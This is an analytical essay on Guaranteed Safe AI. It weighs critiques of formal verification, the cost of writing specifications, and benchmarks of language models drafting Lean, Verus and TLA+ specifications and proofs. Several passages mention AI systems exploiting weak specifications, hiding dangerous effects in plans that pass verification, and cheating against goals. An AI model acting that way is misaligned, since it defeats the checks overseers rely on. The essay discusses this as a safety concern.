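The two substantial critiques that *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* identifies are Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) and Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk "Formal Verification is Overrated".

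Dickson objects that any guarantee would apply only to a simplified model of the world. The response accepts this but argues that an incomplete model can still support a sound conclusion if it allows for everything that can really happen. For example, a model that gives only an upper bound of 50 degrees for a temperature is accurate if the temperature always stays below 50, even though the model doesn't predict the exact value.

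seL4 shows both the strength and the weakness of this reply. Its proof covers malicious programs without predicting what they will do, but its hardware model left out the cache fault that could crash the kernel. Making a model more permissive helps only with possibilities its writers have thought of. It also makes useful actions harder to approve. If the model lets every pedestrian step into the road at any moment, a self-driving car may be unable to move.

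Dickson also argues that a guarantee needs detailed and complete data about the starting state of the relevant parts of the world. According to the response, only a deterministic model needs this, and a model that works with ranges can start from an approximate measurement. This is a good rebuttal where sensors have known error limits. For example, a car can keep a safe distance without knowing its exact speed. The rebuttal is less helpful when the relevant fact is whether a user intends to misuse an answer.

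Another objection is that proofs about software do not cover physical processes. Dickson notes that the proofs about the software on the Perseverance Mars lander did not cover the landing itself, or a defective transistor in the computer. The response agrees that existing verified systems are simpler than the ones the proposal needs, and that building them takes a lot of labour. As grounds for optimism, it cites a table-tennis robot trained in a simulation that represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The response judges this approximation good enough for beating most people, but acknowledges that the model had no certified limit on its error. The robot therefore shows that a rough model can be useful, but not that one can support a safety guarantee.

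Dickson would find the proposals more reasonable if they promised only rough estimates of failure rates, but he thinks most advocates want proofs that the rate is zero. The response calls this a false choice, because a proof can also establish that a risk is at most 1 per cent. It is right about the framework, which explicitly includes such bounds. However, the bound depends on how often the model is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a plan that is safe according to the model is really safe with probability at least:

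- (1 − ε)ⁿ.

A controller that acts once a minute takes 525,600 steps in a year. If ε is one in a million, the formula guarantees only a 59 per cent chance of a safe year. To guarantee 99 per cent, ε must be about one in 52 million, or about one model error a century. Some errors would do no damage, so the real risk could be lower, but few domains have records long enough to confirm such a small ε.

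Finally, Dickson expects any guarantees to cover only short periods. The response argues that short guarantees can still be useful if a simpler backup controller is ready to take over. The verifier then only has to show that the system will remain in a state from which the backup can recover, and it can repeat this check every few steps. A runtime monitor can also switch to the backup when observations don't match the model.

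This design suits a vehicle that can pull over, but not a chatbot that has already given someone dangerous instructions, because no backup can retract them. It also requires the specification's writers to define the states from which recovery is possible.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue more generally that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage because other people can then challenge them. They also argue that an AI system able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible. But people might be unable to read or check such a system's model, and the proposal needs one they can read and check.

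### Where the comparison with past projects breaks down

The short drafting times of past projects don't show that a safety specification for an AI system would take little effort, because the specification would depend on a world model. The specification itself could be much shorter than seL4's specification or the DynamoDB model, since it has to state only what must not happen. seL4's integrity rule was short because its terms referred to a 4,900-line specification that already described every operation of the kernel. For an AI system, the world model would have to define the safety specification's terms. The safety specification might fit on a page while the world model grew longer than anything the earlier projects wrote, and the proof effort would probably grow faster than the model.

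The proof may also become a weaker check on the specification if an AI system searches for any plan the verifier will accept. Failed proofs exposed many errors in seL4's specification because the designers had built a kernel that worked sensibly. With an AI system searching for plans, a specification that is too strict lets no plan pass, which gives people a reason to investigate, but one that is too weak lets a bad plan pass without a failed proof to expose the error.

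Programmers were another safeguard in conventional software. IronFleet's specification allowed the server to count a request twice, but its programmers had prevented this anyway. A well-trained AI system may also avoid harmful behaviour that its specification permits, but provable safety is meant to work without relying on this. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that an imperfect proxy for harm may work in ordinary situations and fail once a system optimises against it, which is known as Goodhart's law. They conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate when the AI system is good at planning. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* lists the related concern that an intelligent system could hide dangerous effects in a plan that passes verification. Errors like the 150 or so in seL4's specification might therefore be much more dangerous if an AI system were searching the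 specification for loopholes.

Reuse favours the AI proposals. seL4's specification describes one kernel, but a definition of acceptable risk on a power grid could apply to every AI system that controls the grid. Dalrymple and colleagues expect this reuse to spread the cost of specification over many systems. The saving would be smaller if the world model needed frequent revision, or if a more capable AI system found gaps that earlier ones had missed.

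Specification writers can also avoid some difficult definitions by specifying the whole system instead of each part. For example, engineers can require that a car not hit anything, even though nobody can define correct object recognition for every possible camera image. They can also begin with narrow targets, as ARIA now does. Success with those would be valuable, but the evidence would apply mainly to similar targets, and we would learn little about how to define harm from verifying a network gateway.

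### Money, skilled people or knowing what to write

Money does not seem to limit the drafting of specifications. At an illustrative £150,000 per person-year, ARIA's £59 million would pay for about 390 person-years, more than 14 times the effort that went into designing, building and verifying seL4. The four person-months of drafting for seL4 would cost £50,000 at that rate. Cost is a greater concern for the proofs. ARIA cites 27 person-years for seL4 and 6 for CompCert as evidence that verification has been too expensive for wide use. Those figures cover whole projects, so they are weak evidence of what the specifications cost.

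Skilled people are harder to find than money, since a team needs to understand security, large software systems, formal proof and AI. Even so, ARIA planned to fund three to six teams to build verified components and one to attack them, and by late 2026 it was backing eight cybersecurity projects. Enough suitable applicants evidently came forward for a programme of that size, but a much larger one might not find enough.

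The supply-chain team's 80 interviews suggest a different limit, which is lack of knowledge about the work being specified. The team had to find out how the work is done and where AI might help before anyone could write formal rules. ARIA likewise considers the knowledge of people who run critical systems essential to getting cybersecurity specifications right. It also notes that processor behaviour is often defined only in documents hundreds of pages long, with ambiguities that emerge when two implementations disagree. A larger budget can help reduce this kind of ignorance by paying for interviews, measurements and experts' time.

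Funding can't settle disagreements about values. Ammann wants specifications to be "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection", and lists how to achieve this among the programme's open challenges. ARIA can pay people to deliberate about how much risk of a blackout is acceptable, but they may still disagree about what p should be. Someone must then have the authority to choose, as Arm's architects did when two descriptions of their processor conflicted.

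## Specifications drafted by language models

The main reply to worries about cost is that language models can write both the specification and the proof. A model can produce a draft within minutes, but it is less clear how often the draft matches what somebody wanted, or how much human work it takes to check.

### From a sentence to a formal statement

Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, illustrate the task with a search through a sorted array. The informal requirement is to return the first position at which a number k occurs, counting from 0, or −1 if k does not occur. A model might draft this:

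- precondition: arr[i] ≤ arr[i+1] for every i;
- postcondition: if pos = −1, then k does not occur in arr; otherwise arr[pos] = k.

Software first checks the draft's syntax and types, and this draft would pass. The next step is to test it on examples. If the array is 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 and k is 20, the right answer is 1, and the draft accepts it. But it also accepts 3, because arr[3] is 20 too. The draft omits the requirement that pos be the first match, and only testing it with a wrong answer can reveal that. Adding the clause arr[i] ≠ k for every i < pos fixes the error.

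Preconditions need the same treatment. If the model had written "<" for "≤", the specification would not cover arrays with repeated values, so a program could pass verification and still fail on those arrays.

The next step is to search for statements that are too easy to satisfy. The quick checks that Goldweber and colleagues used on verified codebases would work here, as would coverage measurement once a program and a proof exist. This step matters more when a model also writes the program, because a weak postcondition makes it easy to cheat. The mathematician Terence Tao warns in Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* that AI systems with a goal "will cheat like crazy to achieve the goal".

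A person has to read the specification and compare it with what they wanted. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that does part of this work. One model translates the specification back into English without seeing the original requirement, so it can't simply repeat the requirement. A second model then compares the translation with the requirement. In one test, the requirement was to remove the first element of an array, but the formal contract specified removing the last one. The translation described the contract correctly, and the second model detected the mismatch.

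Amster and colleagues tested the tool on 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal statements in four languages. On the 362 pairs in Dafny, it flagged 94.5 per cent of the wrong contracts and accepted 91.7 per cent of the right ones. If a team had 1,000 contracts and 50 were wrong, the tool would at these rates flag 47 of the wrong ones and 79 of the right ones. A person would have to read 126 contracts instead of 1,000, and the tool would miss about 3 wrong ones.

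Results would probably be worse on a real project, because the Dafny errors were deliberate changes to short textbook programs. The tool also needs a written requirement for comparison, so it can't detect anything the requirement leaves out.

### How often the drafts are right

Agarwal and colleagues scored specification writing by itself, on 581 problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces. Each model had up to 75 minutes and $2.50 per problem to write a precondition and a postcondition for Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust. The researchers ran each specification on an average of about 234 tests, most of them hidden from the model. Some tests came from "hacks", inputs that contestants devise to break one another's programs. A specification counted as correct only if it gave the correct result on every test.

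Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 77.8 per cent of the problems, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex on 57.8 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1 per cent. The three open-weight models scored between 21.5 and 25.5 per cent. GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 76.6 per cent if the researchers had used only tests that a specification should accept. The full set of tests can still miss errors, so the true success rates may be somewhat lower.

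An earlier benchmark, *CLEVER* (2025), is stricter. For each of its 161 problems, the model must prove its specification equivalent to a hidden one that a person wrote. The best result in 2025 was 3 problems. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) repeated the test with newer models, and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 67 problems over three rounds of attempts.

Errors in the benchmark explained much of the remaining gap. Sosso and colleagues found that 80 of the 161 human-written specifications were arguably wrong, and CLEVER's creators accepted all of these findings. In 15 problems, the specification had "P and Q" instead of the intended "if P, then Q". For a square root, the first form would be "the input is positive and the result is its root", which no program can satisfy for a negative input. The intended form would be "if the input is positive, the result is its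 root". In 13 other problems, the English description allowed a reading that differed from the reference specification.

Opus 4.6 wrote a valid specification for 159 of the 161 problems, if any defensible reading of a problem counts. This is weaker evidence than the Codeforces scores because the judgments of validity came from the model itself, and Sosso and colleagues inspected them but did not test them independently. The problems are also short exercises, though on exercises of this kind the models appear to make fewer mistakes than the people who wrote the answer key.

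The same audit supports the concern that a proof is a weaker check on a specification when an AI system is working to satisfy it. The three AI systems wrote programs and proved them correct for 34, 33 and 24 of the problems with a flawed reference specification.

Drafting a specification from an existing program carries a different risk. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three models an English requirement and a C program that might or might not meet it. For the 903 faulty programs, a faithful specification should make verification fail. The researchers could confirm that each model's specification was faithful for only about a quarter of these programs.

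Of the faulty programs, 33 passed verification against GPT-5.5's specifications. In 6 cases the specification was too weak, and in the other 27 the model had copied the program's mistake into the specification, the risk the PikeOS team warned about. The figure of a quarter probably understates what the models can do, because the researchers switched off the models' extended reasoning and their automatic checks could not classify another 303 of GPT-5.5's specifications.

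Wang and colleagues also show why a high pass rate can mislead. One correct program computes the number of cells in a rhombus as 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 saw only the code, it copied this formula into the specification, and the verifier accepted the program immediately. When it also saw the requirement, which builds the rhombus layer by layer, its specification followed that construction, and the verifier could not prove that the program satisfied it. The first specification passed because it repeated the code, and it would have repeated a wrong formula too.

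Language models score much lower when they write design models in TLA+. *TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) gave six language models English descriptions of 100 specifications from public repositories. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote valid TLA+ for 87 of them, but only 16 passed the model checker. Many failures came from mismatched names, and supplying the names raised the score to 26. Even a pass can mean little, because of the 30 specifications that passed from the three strongest models, 9 described systems that never left their initial state and another 9 checked only that variables had values of the right type.

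These models date from 2025, so newer ones may do considerably better. *SysMoBench* (2025) also uses TLA+, but has language models describe how a real system behaves, based on its code. This is closer to writing a world model than a safety specification.

### Proofs for about a dollar each

In May 2026, proofs were still harder for language models to write than specifications. *VeriContest* (2026), a benchmark of about a thousand contest problems in Rust, reports a best score of 57 per cent for writing specifications and 14 per cent for writing proofs.

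Five months later, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, reported proofs for every problem. They restated the benchmark's specifications as 1,325 theorems in Lean, and Claude Opus 5.5 proved them all in about 35 hours for $1,792. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20.

The jump from 14 to 100 per cent reflects both better models and more attempts. The original test allowed one attempt, while Serbanuta and colleagues allowed 40 rounds of checking and revision. They also ran Opus 5.5 on the 50 problems from the original Verus task with the longest published proofs. It proved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten. The researchers work for a company that verifies code for customers, so they have an interest in good results, but anyone with the Lean files can recheck the proofs.

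One of the programs reverses the digits of a number. Opus 5.5 had to find a loop invariant stating that the digits still to process and the result so far are never negative, and that continuing from any point gives the expected answer. It did so unaided and wrote about 150 lines of proof in two minutes. At the seL4 team's rate of about 1,250 lines a month, a person would have needed two or three days. The comparison is rough, because a kernel's invariants are far harder to find than this one. But invariants took up most of the effort in seL4's first refinement, so faster proofs would save the most work there.

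Success rates had already been rising on problems that supply the specification. *VERINA* (2025) separates specification, code and proof tasks in Lean. On its problems, *WybeCoder* (2026) reports a 64.6 per cent success rate for producing both code and proof using GPT-5, and *P³* (2026) later reports 74.6 per cent with a different method.

Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced on 20 November 2026 that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of Claude. *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, in Hindustan Times, reports that the proof is about 17 million lines of Lean and that the organisation that develops Lean said it had "full confidence" in it after running the checker. The proof is 28 times as long as all the seL4 proofs combined were in 2017. Such proofs may be expensive. Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist in Delhi, says in *As AI solves complex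 maths problems, researchers ask*, in The Indian Express, that companies like OpenAI spend millions of dollars' worth of computing and energy on them.

The Riemann hypothesis is also unusually easy to specify, because mathematicians agreed long ago on what it states. Software rarely comes with an agreed statement of what it should do. *Vero* (2026) tests whether AI agents can build and verify whole software repositories, but people first oversee the preparation of the definitions and specifications, and the agents may not change them.

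### Which costs fall

In an earlier project, seL4's capDL description, specification was 30 per cent of the work. If models had cut the proof work to a tenth and left the specification work unchanged, specification would have been 81 per cent of the total.

Language models also make drafting cheaper, since $2.50 was enough for most of Gemini's specifications to pass. They should remove some of the work of revision as well. Adding reply capabilities to seL4 took a person-year of re-verification, and a model that repairs proofs could remove much of that. Discovering an error late would then matter less. But when a proof fails, somebody still has to decide whether the program or the specification is wrong, and that depends on what people wanted the program to do.

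Validation effort is likely to fall least. If a system had 100 functions as hard to specify as the Codeforces problems, Gemini's success rate would leave about 22 wrong specifications, and someone would have to find them. A model could check the specifications, but it would probably catch only some of the errors. When GPT-5.3-Codex judged its own specifications, it approved 49 of the 191 wrong ones. At that rate, 5 or 6 of the 22 would go undetected.

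Agarwal and colleagues could find the errors because contestants had produced years of right and wrong answers to these problems. A new requirement has no such collection, so the team must write its own tests and decide for each one what the system should do. A model can turn "brakes suddenly" into a formula in seconds, but the team must still decide whether a safe distance at 100 km/h is 10 metres or 83.

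### Will specification become the bottleneck?

Agarwal and colleagues think the bottleneck is already moving from code and proofs to specifications. Their best evidence is that GPT-5.3-Codex could write a correct Python program for 153 of 187 problems for which it had written a wrong specification. Its difficulty with most of these problems was evidently in stating formally what a solution is, rather than in solving them.

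In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026), of Microsoft Research, calls translating what users want into checkable specifications the "key challenge" that will decide whether AI makes software more reliable or just more abundant. Serbanuta and colleagues, who build verification tools, say they do not yet know how far their results carry over to customers' code, for which someone has to write the specifications from scratch. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, reports that &Truth, co-founded by the Stanford professor Clark Barrett, is among those building AI to verify software in hours or days. Metz adds that someone must first specify how the software should behave, and that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong in use.

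The opposing view is that models will help people work out their requirements as well as formalise them. Lahiri also presents this view and surveys early research that supports it. In one line of work, a model proposes tests that distinguish between the likely readings of a request, and the user's answers lead to more correct programs. In another, AI-written postconditions caught real bugs that earlier methods had missed.

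For the array search, a model could ask the user whether 3 is an acceptable answer when k is 20, or whether only 1 is. The user can answer without reading formal notation, which would have helped the Frama-C customer who felt overwhelmed by inductive definitions. Amster and colleagues offer evidence that models can also check specifications. The CLEVER audit suggests that, on short exercises, there may soon be few errors to catch.

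Asking questions works only if the model thinks of the right ones. Sosso and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 to list every admissible reading of the problems where its second round of attempts had not matched the reference specification. The reference was sound for 24 of these problems, and the model's list contained a provable match for only 9 of them. For some of the other 15, the list may have contained a match that was not proved. Still, a user choosing from such a list could easily find their intended reading missing.

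The optimistic view is well supported for small, well-described tasks, and the support may soon grow. The specification scores come from older models than Opus 5.5, which proved all the VeriContest theorems, so the present gap between writing specifications and proving theorems could be smaller than it looks. The case for a bottleneck is stronger where requirements are incomplete or people disagree about them. A contest problem has an official answer, and a model that asks good questions can find out what one user wants. But a safety specification for a power grid would have to satisfy many people who may answer the same question differently, and none of these studies tested a model on a task like that.
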